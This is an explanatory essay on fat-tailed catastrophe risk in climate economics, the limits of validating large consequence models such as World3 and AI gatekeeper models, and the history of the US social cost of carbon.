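Well-being has the same form as in DICE, so an extra unit of consumption is worth C⁻ᵑ to people whose consumption is C. With η at 2, the extra unit is worth 100 times as much as it is today if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth. This value grows without limit as C approaches zero.

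How much should people today give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption at the future date? The answer is

E[M] = β ∫ e⁻ᵑʸ f(y) dy

where β is the discount for time preference, f(y) is the probability density of y, and e⁻ᵑʸ is C⁻ᵑ in another form. The integral covers every possible future, including ruin.

If y has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, the expected value of βe⁻ᵑʸ is β exp(−ημ + ½η²s²). This is finite because the tail of a normal distribution falls faster than e⁻ᵑʸ rises.

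But nobody knows s. People have to estimate it from n observations, which Weitzman likens to the findings of n studies, and from a prior belief in which the weight on each value of s is proportional to s⁻ᵏ. Averaging the normal curves over all the values of s that remain possible gives a Student-t distribution:

f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n + k)/2)

Here v is the sample variance. Far from the mean, this density falls only as a power of y. If n + k is 10, doubling the distance divides the density by about 1,000 but squares e⁻ᵑʸ. Beyond some point, the value of an extra unit therefore grows faster than the density shrinks, and the integral is infinite. More studies move that point further out but never remove it. Weitzman shows that the result doesn't depend on starting from a normal distribution.

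Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, uses a simpler model that makes the effect easy to calculate. Warming of T °C leaves people with 1/(1 + T) of their consumption, and η is 2. He compares a thin-tailed distribution, in which the chance of exceeding T is e^(−T/2), with a fat-tailed one, in which it is (1 + T)^(−4/3). Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5 °C. The table shows the expected value of an extra unit of consumption if the modeller ignores warming above a cut-off.

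| Cut-off | Consumption left at the cut-off | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 17% | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 °C | 9% | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| 20 °C | 5% | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| 100 °C | 1% | 13.0 | 41.4 |
| 1,000 °C | 0.1% | 13.0 | 198 |

The temperatures in the last two rows are physically absurd and serve only to represent different degrees of ruin. If η is 3, the expected welfare loss follows the same pattern, levelling off at 6 under the thin tail and growing without limit under the fat tail.

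A modeller who stops at 20 °C misses almost nothing if the tail is thin, but no cut-off is safe if it is fat. Simulations also have an unintended cut-off because they contain a limited number of runs. In 10,000 runs, the number used for GIVE, a disaster with a probability of one in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing.

### A floor under consumption

Weitzman did not conclude that the world should spend all its income on preventing climate change. He made the answer finite by setting a floor, D, below which consumption cannot fall because people would die. To choose the floor, he used the value that people place on survival:

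D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1))

λ is the value of a life as a multiple of yearly consumption per person. For an ordinary individual, Weitzman takes it to be about 100, judging from studies of what people pay to reduce their risk of death. With η at 2, the floor is then about 1% of today's consumption. He thinks λ should be much higher for the survival of civilisation, or of life on Earth. At 1,000, the floor is 0.1%.

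The result now depends heavily on λ. Weitzman gives the example of a one-in-200 chance of a catastrophe that ends life. With η at 2, λ at 1,000 and no discounting, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid it. That share falls to 33% if λ is 100 and rises to 98% if λ is 10,000. He thinks we can hope at most to get the order of magnitude right, even for λ.

More data only partly solves the problem. Enough observations will bring the estimate to its true value if the floor is fixed, but a large enough λ can still make the estimate arbitrarily large for any given number of observations. A modeller therefore can't show that ignoring the extreme tail is harmless without first deciding what the survival of civilisation is worth.

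Weitzman argued that climate modellers who leave out the extremes should have to show why they don't matter, and that simulations should include losses of 99% of consumption or more. He suggested sampling the worst cases far more often than their probability warrants, so that a limited number of runs would include some of them.

### How much of the theorem survives its critics?

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts the mathematics but argues that it requires special conditions, in which harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under those conditions, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10 to the power of a million. But societies tolerate tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

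Even a fat tail does not always make the expected value of an extra unit infinite. If the probability density of C falls in proportion to Cᵏ near zero, that expected value is finite whenever η is less than k + 1. If k is 2, for example, it is finite when η is 2 but infinite when η is 4. (This k describes the tail of consumption and is not Weitzman's k.) *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) likewise says that the theorem holds only under "limited conditions".

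To see whether real disasters meet the condition, Nordhaus examined changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases. He concluded that the tail was too thin to produce an infinite result unless η was at least about 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. This is useful evidence about wars and failed states, but the countries affected could still trade with and get help from the rest of the world, and the record includes no collapse of the whole world economy. The tail also looked fatter when he kept only the most severe declines, although he had few of them.

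Nordhaus has a stronger case against Weitzman's climate numbers. Weitzman averaged the upper ends of 22 published estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and got a 5% chance of more than 7 °C. To account for carbon that warming might release from thawing soils and the seabed, he then assumed a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. He admitted that these were "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Nordhaus points out that averaging the extremes of separate studies ignores the information gained by combining them. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, pooling them gives a far narrower range than averaging their upper limits. He also used ice cores to argue that climate sensitivity can't exceed about 12 °C. Weitzman had already answered that even if temperature has a ceiling, the damage at that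 temperature is almost unknown.

Other critics asked whether an infinite value has any bearing on policy. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sets out their argument. If the first guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinitely valuable, people today should provide more than none. Once they have guaranteed a reasonable amount, consumption can't fall to zero, and further units have a finite value. Millner replies that nobody can make such a guarantee, since cutting emissions only makes a catastrophe less likely. When he allows for this, the expected loss is finite only if

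g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

where the probability density of extreme warming falls as T⁻ᵍ and consumption falls as T⁻ᵞ. For the Roe-Baker distribution of climate sensitivity, g is 2. With damage that grows as the square of temperature, as in DICE, η has to be below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damage curve, it has to be below 1.15. The working paper for DICE-2023 sets it at 1.5, so a common damage function and a well-known distribution can produce an infinite loss at ordinary values. If no affordable policy thins the tail enough, the calculation can't identify a sensible amount to spend.

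Pindyck also rejects the assumption of unlimited harm. He writes that zero consumption usually means death, which makes an extra unit of consumption extremely valuable but not infinitely so. He therefore caps that value at the level it reaches at a chosen temperature. With the cap at 5 °C, his formulas give an expected value of 10.4 under the thin-tailed distribution of warming and 7.9 under the fat-tailed one. The thin-tailed figure is higher because that distribution puts more probability on moderately severe warming, with a 22% chance of at least 3 °C compared with 16%. With the cap at 20 °C, the expected value is 13.0 under the thin-tailed distribution and 20.8 under the fat-tailed one.

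Strong climate action can therefore be justified without a fat tail, and finding one doesn't always strengthen the case. But the two results differ only because of where Pindyck caps the rise in value, a choice much like Weitzman's choice of λ.

Millner finds the objection to the utility function convincing. He shows that a more general function keeps the loss finite even with fat tails, and can make the result fairly insensitive to them. Choosing that function means deciding how bad a catastrophe would be for society, which surveys of individual preferences may not settle. He shows that combining people's preferences can produce a society that treats a catastrophe as infinitely bad even if no individual does, because a few extremely cautious people dominate the total.

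The result also depends on how a model counts people who die or are never born. Millner points out that Weitzman and his critics implicitly judge an outcome by average well-being, so a disaster that killed most people but left the survivors comfortable might hardly affect the assessment. He prefers critical-level utilitarianism, under which an additional life improves the world only if its well-being is above a set level. He finds that this reduces the influence of catastrophes on the result.

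*Testing the dismal theorem* looked for fat tails in estimates of the social cost of carbon. Two of three widely used integrated assessment models showed no sign of a tail fat enough to make the expected value infinite. The third showed signs of one at low discount rates, and a collection of published estimates gave the theorem qualified support. This kind of test can only find extremes that the models allow, so the two negative results are weak evidence about the real world.

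Replying to critics, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the theorem's technicalities. That was reasonable, because although setting any limit on how bad an outcome can be removes the infinity, the size of the remaining finite number may depend mostly on that limit. This problem is serious when nobody has observed the worst outcomes and the harm could reach everyone, but much less so when the loss has a known maximum, such as the destruction of one factory.

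### Narrower estimates of warming, and tipping points

Climate scientists have since lowered their estimates of the chance of extreme warming. Pindyck wrote in 2015 that uncertainty about climate sensitivity had grown over the previous decade and would probably persist. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from physical processes, the modern temperature record and ancient climates, and put the sensitivity between 2.3 and 4.7 °C with 90% probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted a slightly wider range of 2 to 5 °C in 2021. The sensitivity estimated to have a 5% chance of being exceeded fell from about 7 °C to about 5 °C, largely because scientists combined independent evidence, as Nordhaus had recommended.

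Climate sensitivity is still disputed. James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 that the best estimate should be about 4.5 °C, compared with the IPCC's 3 °C. Narrowing the range for temperature also doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how much damage 5 °C of warming would do.

Modellers have also begun to represent particular tipping points. In 2021 Simon Dietz, James Rising, Thomas Stoerk and Gernot Wagner included eight in one IAM, among them thawing permafrost, melting ice sheets, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a slowdown of the Atlantic currents that carry heat north. They took the behaviour of each from earlier studies. Together the tipping points raised the SCC by about 25%, with about a 10% chance of more than doubling it. Most of the increase came from seabed methane and permafrost. By comparison, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% more than doubled the SCC in GIVE.

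Steve Keen, Timothy Lenton and colleagues objected in 2022 that these results could not be reconciled with the scientific literature. In the model, tipping points cut world consumption by about 1% at 3 °C and only 1.4% at 6 °C. Dietz and his co-authors replied that their work was informative even though the figures were probably a lower bound. They had warned in the original paper that it left out some tipping points and many interactions and kinds of harm. This is a fair defence of the research, but a probable lower bound on harm can't show that an action is safe. Barrage and Nordhaus added the 1% figure at 3 °C to the damage function in DICE-2023, so the standard model now includes it as a best estimate. Howard and Sterner's 2025 analysis, which defines catastrophe more broadly, adds about nine percentage points at 3 °C.

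Leaving a process out of a model can even reverse the apparent effect of a tipping point. In the 2021 model, weaker Atlantic currents slightly lowered the SCC because they would cool some northern countries. Felix Schaumann and Eduardo Alastrué de Asenjo pointed out in 2025 that weaker currents also reduce the amount of carbon the ocean absorbs, which leaves more carbon dioxide in the air and raises the SCC.

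### Several catastrophes at once

Besides climate change, Weitzman lists pandemics, biotechnology, asteroids, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems" as risks that may have fat tails. If the expected loss from each is infinite, the theorem can't help a government choose between them. Weitzman ranked them by how much people know about them. Astronomers have data on orbits and past collisions, and he judged a large asteroid impact about 10,000 times less likely over two centuries than warming of 20 °C. That ranking relies on his crude 1% estimate of the probability of such warming.

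Finite losses cause trouble too. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which people would give up 10% of GDP to avoid if it were the only one. Nobody can spend 120% of GDP. Ian Martin and Pindyck worked out the consequences in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). In their model, catastrophes strike at random and independently, and each permanently destroys part of the world's consumption. Let w₁ and w₂ be the shares of consumption that people would give up for good to remove each of two catastrophes on its own. The share they would give up to remove both, w₁₂, follows from

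(1 − w₁₂)^(1−η) − 1 = [(1 − w₁)^(1−η) − 1] + [(1 − w₂)^(1−η) − 1]

Suppose η is 2. People would give up 50% of consumption to eliminate the risk of a terrible pandemic, and eliminating it costs 10%. They would give up 20% to eliminate the risk of a climate catastrophe, which costs 15%. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. By the formula, however, removing both risks is worth 56% of consumption, well short of the 70% obtained by adding the two values. Once the pandemic risk is gone, removing the climate risk is worth only 11% of consumption, less than its 15% cost, so society should pay for the first project and not the second.

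Preventing the pandemic makes the climate project less valuable. While the pandemic risk remains, a climate catastrophe might strike people whom a pandemic has already made poor, and losing a fifth of their consumption would hurt them more than it would hurt richer people. If preventing the pandemic cost 60% of consumption, it would not be worth doing, and the climate project would be worthwhile again. The right decision on climate therefore depends on the cost of preventing pandemics, which climate models do not include. For Pindyck's twelve catastrophes, the same formula gives a combined value of about 57% of consumption.

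The example assumes that preventing one catastrophe doesn't make another more likely. Weitzman raised the harder case when he asked how to compare the tail of climate risk with the tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. If a remedy has its own small chance of disaster, a government faces a fat tail whether it allows the remedy or blocks it. When both expected losses are infinite, comparing them gives the government no reason to prefer either choice.

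## How can anyone tell whether such a model is right?

A weather service that issues a forecast every six hours for five years makes about 7,300 forecasts, and it can compare each one with the weather that followed. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) calls this a "weather-like" task. A "climate-like" task offers few such comparisons or none, because the forecast concerns conditions nobody has seen or a date beyond the model's working life. Examples include forecasting how an economy would fare at 5 °C of warming, or how the euro would respond if Greece left it. The power-market rule is also climate-like, because nobody can score a ten-year forecast until ten years after the decision.

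### Why a match with the data is not proof

Regulators sometimes have to attest that a model is trustworthy before they rely on it. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, asked what such an assurance can mean, using examples from groundwater and nuclear waste. They argue that people can verify a claim only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing outside the symbols affects the result. A GS AI verifier works within a closed system when it shows that a plan meets the specification inside the model. But the model describes an open system, where its users don't fully know the inputs and causes they left out can affect the outcome.

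Observations can refute such a model but can't prove it right. Suppose a power-market model exactly reproduces last year's spare capacity. It may have overstated both closures and new building by two gigawatts. Those errors cancel in an ordinary year, but they may not cancel under a new rule that speeds up closures and stops building. Models that assume different causes can also match the same record equally well, so the record gives no reason to choose between them.

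Modellers often fit a model to part of the record and test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues observe that the model usually fails this test at first and the modellers then adjust it, so the test data are used for fitting too. They cite a review of five groundwater studies that compared forecasts with later events. None of the models had predicted accurately, and several modellers had used records too short to show the normal range of conditions.

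Oreskes and colleagues accept that nobody can verify any scientific theory by this standard, so climate models and AI gatekeepers are not unusual in failing it. The researchers prefer to speak of confirmation, which comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of successful predictions. A regulator can then ask whether a model is good enough for a particular decision. A model that forecasts average prices well may be adequate for setting a tariff but useless for judging a one-in-a-thousand risk of blackout.

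### Probabilities inside the model

Thompson and Smith use "model-land" to mean the hypothetical world in which a model's assumptions hold. If 900 of 1,000 runs fall within some range, the outcome has a 90% chance of falling within that range in model-land. Anyone who reports 90% as the real-world chance is assuming that the model's structure is perfect.

In 2013, the IPCC allowed for error in its climate models. The models gave a range for warming by 2100 that covered the central 90% of their results, but the IPCC's experts put the chance that actual warming would fall within that range at only about two-thirds. That raised the chance of warming outside the range from 10% to about 33%. Thompson and Smith find that economists more often present the spread of a model's results as the real probability. Before the crisis of 2007–08, many central banks used models with no financial sector, so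 those models could not have produced a banking collapse however many times they were run.

The IPCC's corrected range is more credible than the raw range, but nobody can test that judgement until 2100 either. Adding detail does not always help, because each new process makes a model harder to calibrate and can make it less accurate.

### How a small error in an equation grows

Let x be the number of fish in a pond, as a share of the most it could hold. A modeller believes that the number changes each year as follows:

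next x = 3.83 x(1 − x)

In fact poachers, whom the modeller left out, take about 0.8% of the fish each year, which lowers the multiplier to 3.80.

| Year | Model, correct start (50.5%) | Model, start 1% too low (50.0%) | Real pond (start 50.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% | 18% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 68% |
| 8 | 16% | 16% | 53% |
| 9 | 50% | 50% | 95% |

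The error in the starting value does no harm, because the model's equation draws nearby values onto the same three-year cycle. The missing poachers hardly matter in the first year, but by the eighth the pond holds more than three times as many fish as the model predicts. Running the model from a thousand slightly different starting values wouldn't reveal the problem, because the runs would all give about 16% and the forecast would look almost certain.

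In other equations, including the real pond's, small starting errors do grow, which is called the butterfly effect. Forecasters can handle this by running the model from many starting values and treating the spread of results as probabilities, if the equation is right. Thompson and Smith call sensitivity to the equation itself the "hawkmoth effect". Frigg, Bradley and colleagues conclude from it, in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, that even the slightest structural error compromises a nonlinear model's ability to produce predictions fit for decisions.

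Critics think this goes too far. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) accepts that structural error sometimes seems to destroy a forecast faster than ordinary chaos, but asks how common this is. The pond example partly supports them, because it depends on two multipliers that lie on either side of about 3.828, where the three-year cycle begins. They also object to the use of theorems about structural stability. Such a theorem can show that a slightly altered system differs in kind from the original over unlimited time, but not how large the forecast error will be after a week or fifty years.

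Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail and that the limit holds when a model is structurally unstable. Their reply doesn't settle which models are unstable or how soon the instability matters. Weather models contain structural errors and still forecast well for days, and Thompson and Smith grant that a flawed model can stay useful for quite a long time, so the general claim is too strong. But a small error in an equation may still have a large effect on a long forecast. Finding out whether it does in a given model requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, which aren't available for climate-like tasks.

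### World3 after fifty years

World3 has the best known track record of any whole-world model. It is the model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote for the Club of Rome. World3 uses about 150 linked variables to simulate population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. In its standard run, extracting resources takes a growing share of capital as they become scarce. This leaves less capital for farming, health services and new factories, so output falls, and then population falls too.

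In "Measurement without Data" (1973), Nordhaus attacked a simpler predecessor of World3, which Jay Forrester had published in *World Dynamics*. He complained that Forrester had drawn none of its variables or relationships from data. Nordhaus told Oltmans in *On Growth* (1974) that Forrester assumed population grows faster as people get richer, whereas almost every study had found the opposite. The model also lacked technical progress and prices.

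Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018), Ugo Bardi's defence of the model, recounts Forrester's reply to Nordhaus. Nordhaus had plotted one equation with everything else held constant and compared it with data from real countries, where everything else was changing. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates varied with income roughly as they do in the data. Forrester was right that the comparison was unfair, but his test shows only that the equations together can match past data. A model whose errors cancel out could also pass it.

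Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, used a small growth model to show how much depends on technical progress:

g = −0.25n − 0.125μ + 1.25h

Here g is the growth of output per person, n is population growth, μ is the share of remaining resources used each year, and h is technical progress. He set n at 1% and μ at 0.5%. Without technical progress, people get about 0.3% poorer every year and lose 27% of their income in a century. Any h above 0.25% a year reverses the decline, and the historical rate of technical progress in rich countries is 1% to 2%. With h at 1%, people are two and a half times as rich after a century.

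The World3 team had reported that most of their thousands of runs ended in collapse. Nordhaus replied that they had varied quantities such as the stock of resources but kept the structure that caused the decline. He also conceded that the pessimists could still be right, and that only evidence about the real economy could settle the question. The World3 team could answer that one of their later scenarios assumes technical progress of 4% a year and still ends in a decline, because the technology becomes so expensive.

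Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared four scenarios from the 2004 version with data on ten variables and counted how often each came closest.

| Scenario | Assumption | Outcome | Times closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse from scarce resources | 4 |
| Doubled resources | Twice the non-renewable resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
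| Comprehensive technology | Doubled resources and very fast technical progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology and new social priorities | Stable population and high welfare | 3 |

(Tied scenarios each got a point, and for two variables no scenario fitted well enough.)

Most values lay within 20% of the data. That is a respectable fit, and it counts against the charge that the model could describe any world. But the modellers had recalibrated World3 to data up to about 1990, and Herrington scaled many of the data series to match the scenarios in that year, so the comparison mostly tests the decades since then. The scenarios also barely differ before 2020. Her data ended at about the point where the collapse and soft-landing scenarios begin to diverge, so they couldn't show which was coming.

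A close fit can mislead. In the business-as-usual scenario, food per person was 15% below the real figure, within Herrington's tolerance, but it was falling while the real figure rose. The 1992 baseline run was less accurate still, with food per person peaking in 1994 and then falling by 40% over three decades. World3's scenarios were not intended as exact predictions, but a gatekeeper's model would need to get at least the direction right.

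*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) refitted World3 to newer data. The refitted model still projected collapse, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later. Refitting changes the model's parameter values but not its structure, so the fact that it still projects collapse is weak evidence that the structure is right.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

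A model that has passed every available test may still contain a flaw that nobody has found. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for tiny probabilities. Let X be a disaster, and A the proposition that the argument behind the risk estimate is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A report that puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument holds. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that disaster would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possible flaw adds a risk of one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the reported figure.

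The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced the same scrutiny as the leading ones, and not every serious flaw leads to a retraction. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, expert physicists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

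Their main case is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. An analysis for RHIC, an American collider, put the risk from one exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. With a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. Two researchers found a real flaw after RHIC had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Correcting the flaw gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion, so a flaw doesn't always mean the risk was understated. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo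 Mangano has spoken of such probabilities.

Extra uncertainty might lower a risk estimate of 50% as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Even if the whole argument has a 90% chance of being mistaken, the estimated risk is still about one in ten million.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the model is wrong. If it is one in a million, the total risk is only two in a billion. But anyone who claims a one-in-a-billion risk has to explain why people would probably be safe even if the model were wrong. Suppose a model gives the power-market rule a one-in-a-million chance of causing a major blackout. If there is a 5% chance that the model misses something important, and a 5% chance of a major blackout in that case, the risk is about one in 400, which is above the specification's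 limit of one in a thousand.

A second argument helps if it would fail for different reasons from the first. Physicists gave several reasons why any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. Theory implies that they would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate and were dangerous, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Two AI gatekeepers trained on the same data would probably share many flaws, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

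### Simulated people

Language models offer a new way to build the social half of a whole-world model, and part of this approach can be checked against observations, as weather forecasts are. Researchers ask a model to answer as a particular person would, then compare its answers with that person's own. In late 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues did this using two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The simulated people matched the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

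A broader test in 2025 was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of members of an American survey panel and compared the twins with the real people on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The average correlation was about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Detailed personal data did little to improve predictions of the average answer. The twins also varied less than real people. This is a serious fault in a safety model, because a few unusual traders can disrupt a market.

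A model can imitate people well in the experiments it learned from and behave quite unlike them elsewhere. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did, and it still predicted well when the tasks changed. But when Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory test in which people recall about seven digits, it recalled 256.

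A simulation of a society must also correctly represent how people affect one another. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed such simulations in 2025 and found that many researchers had judged them only by whether the behaviour seemed believable. Newer language models may do better on all these tests, but survey answers and laboratory choices would still be weak evidence of how traders with money at stake will respond to a new rule over ten years.

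### Checks that remain possible

Modellers can still test a model on part of the record they held back, as long as they commit to a forecast first and don't retune the model afterwards. The most useful data come from periods of change. For example, they could fit a power-market model to calm years and test whether it predicts what traders did when another country cut similar payments. If the model includes a language model, the event should be more recent than the language model's training data, which may otherwise contain the result.

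Specialists can also test components separately, comparing the grid equations with measured flows and the bidding equations with past auctions. Outsiders can repeat the analysis, which is how critics found the fault in the Kotz paper before its retraction. The dispute between Nordhaus and Forrester shows that testing components separately is not enough, because components that pass their own tests may still be badly connected.

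Short-range forecasts make some of the problem weather-like, because they can soon be checked against what happens. A model that can't predict next month's bids deserves little trust in its forecasts for year seven. Monitoring after deployment allows more such checks. Thompson and Smith's forecasting systems display a "purple light" when users should not interpret the output as usual, for instance because the model has entered conditions it has no data for. A gatekeeper could refuse approval in the same circumstances.

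These checks are much better at exposing a bad model than at supporting a very small probability. If a disaster does not happen in n independent trials, we can rule out only probabilities above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Directly confirming that the chance of a major blackout within five years is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 five-year periods without one, or 15,000 years of a single country's market. Ord and colleagues suggest instead testing a model's forecasts of smaller, more common accidents, which for the power market might be brief local power cuts. Good forecasts of these support the estimate for a major blackout only if large failures have the same causes as small ones.

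## What happened when regulators relied on large consequence models?

Regulators sometimes have to act on models that nobody can fully test, as US agencies have long done in climate policy and nuclear safety. Federal agencies began using the social cost of carbon in their rules in 2008, and the government stopped using it in 2025. In 1979, the US nuclear regulator stopped endorsing the main result of its first large risk model, but it still uses the method behind it.

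### A court asks for a number

The US government began to price carbon consistently after a federal appeals court rejected fuel economy rules that gave carbon no value (Ninth Circuit, 2007). The court required a value but did not say what it should be. Accounts of the case give two dates because the court reissued its opinion in August 2008, as *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008).

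US agencies at first chose their own values for the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. One Transportation Department rule used $2 for harm inside the United States and $33 for harm worldwide. The Energy Department used a range from $0 to $20, and EPA published preliminary figures of $40 and $68. In 2009 the White House brought the agencies together to agree on consistent values, and the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon published its *Technical Support Document* in 2010. For a tonne emitted that year, the group gave values of $5, $21 and $35, at discount rates of 5%, 3% and 2.5%. It added a fourth value of $65, the 95th percentile of the estimates at a 3% discount rate, to represent worse-than-expected warming damage.

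The group called its figures provisional and planned to revisit them within two years. It also limited their use to rules with a small effect on world emissions, and did not try to assess whether an SCC suits larger policies.

### Why the number kept moving

The table shows the central estimate for a tonne emitted in 2020, except for the $1 to $8 figure, which comes from a 2019 rule on power plants. Values are in 2007 dollars in the first two rows, 2016 dollars in the third and 2020 dollars in the rest.

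| Period | SCC per tonne | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $26 | Agencies adopted the average of three models, with worldwide harm and a 3% discount rate |
| 2013–16 | $42 | The group used newer versions of the same models |
| 2017–20 | $1 to $8 | EPA counted only harm inside the United States, at discount rates of 7% and 3% |
| 2021 | $51 | The government restored the $42 and adjusted it for inflation |
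| 2023 | $190 | EPA used new models and a 2% discount rate |
| 2025 | None | The government withdrew the estimates |

According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA used models and assumptions similar to the working group's during the first Trump administration. The $8 estimate kept the 3% discount rate, so leaving out harm abroad explains nearly all of the fall to $8. Raising the rate to 7% explains the further fall to $1. Neither change was based on new findings about the climate. Supporters of a worldwide figure argue that damage abroad also hurts Americans and that other countries may cut emissions in return. Opponents doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate.

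Inflation explains only the rise from $42 to $51, although Friedman, in a New York Times article from May 2025, links the jump to $190 to inflation. For a tonne emitted in 2030, the working group's models gave $62 at a discount rate of 3% and $89 at 2.5%. EPA's new models gave $140 at 2.5% and $230 at 2%. The new models, together with a discount rate that varies with economic growth, multiplied the SCC by about 1.6, and lowering the rate from 3% to 2% multiplied it by about 2.4.

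Critics could lower the estimate just as easily. In *Social Cost of Carbon*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Gae and Dayaratna (2025) reran DSCIM, one of EPA's new models. At a 2% discount rate, the average cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 fell from $233 to $81 when they ignored all damage after 2150. It fell to $97 with one lower estimate of climate sensitivity and to $18 with another. They also complained that EPA would not give them the code for refitting the damage functions and instead referred them to an outside research group.

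Gae and Dayaratna's complaint about the code is fair, since outsiders can't correct a model they can't run. Their changes to the inputs are harder to defend. Stopping at 2150 treats later damage as zero, and the lower sensitivity estimates are far from the IPCC's central one. They conclude that regulators should not use the model. But leaving the SCC out of a cost-benefit total has the same effect as setting it at zero, and even the lowest of their averages for 2030 is $11.

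### What the SCC achieved in rules and in court

The SCC gave agencies a common figure that they could defend in court. In 2016 the Seventh Circuit, another appeals court, upheld its use in efficiency standards for refrigerators. In 2020 a federal judge in California struck down the repeal of limits on wasted methane, partly because the government had counted only domestic harm. According to Harvard EELP, a university programme that tracks environmental law, the Energy Department kept the working group's approach for some efficiency standards that year, while EPA was using the lower figures.

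Opponents also sued, and in February 2022 a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the $51 estimate and ordered a return to estimates based on domestic harm and the older discount rates. An appeals court suspended that ruling within five weeks and dismissed the case in 2023. It held that the states that sued had not shown an injury, because the president's order did not require any agency to use the estimates in a rule. The court did not decide whether $51 was reasonable. Because the SCC was not binding, a later president could also remove it easily.

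Whether the social cost of carbon (SCC) changed many decisions is less clear. Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz examined major federal rules issued since 2008 and reported in 2015 that including the SCC generally did not alter whether the preferred rule looked better than doing nothing. For many of the rules, fuel savings or cleaner air already outweighed the costs. EPA estimated the net benefits of its largest 2024 vehicle rule at $2 trillion, of which roughly $1.6 trillion came from avoided climate damage, so the rule's benefits would have exceeded its costs by about $400 billion without the SCC.

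### How the government stopped counting

The order of January 2025 disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. The Transportation Department barred use of the estimates nine days later, according to the Sabin Center's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon*. In May, Clark's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute "plainly required" it. Clark expected agencies to need a money value for emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Even if a court required agencies to count tonnes of emissions, he told them not to convert the tonnes into dollars.

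Clark, then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, argued that the uncertainties were too great and that the dollar figures would mislead the public. He listed uncertainties about future economic growth, population, technology and the discount rate, all of which academic critics of IAMs had also raised. He also listed whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which is not a serious scientific dispute. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped bring the SCC into government, told Friedman that a policy can assume climate change does no harm, but that doesn't make the assumption true.

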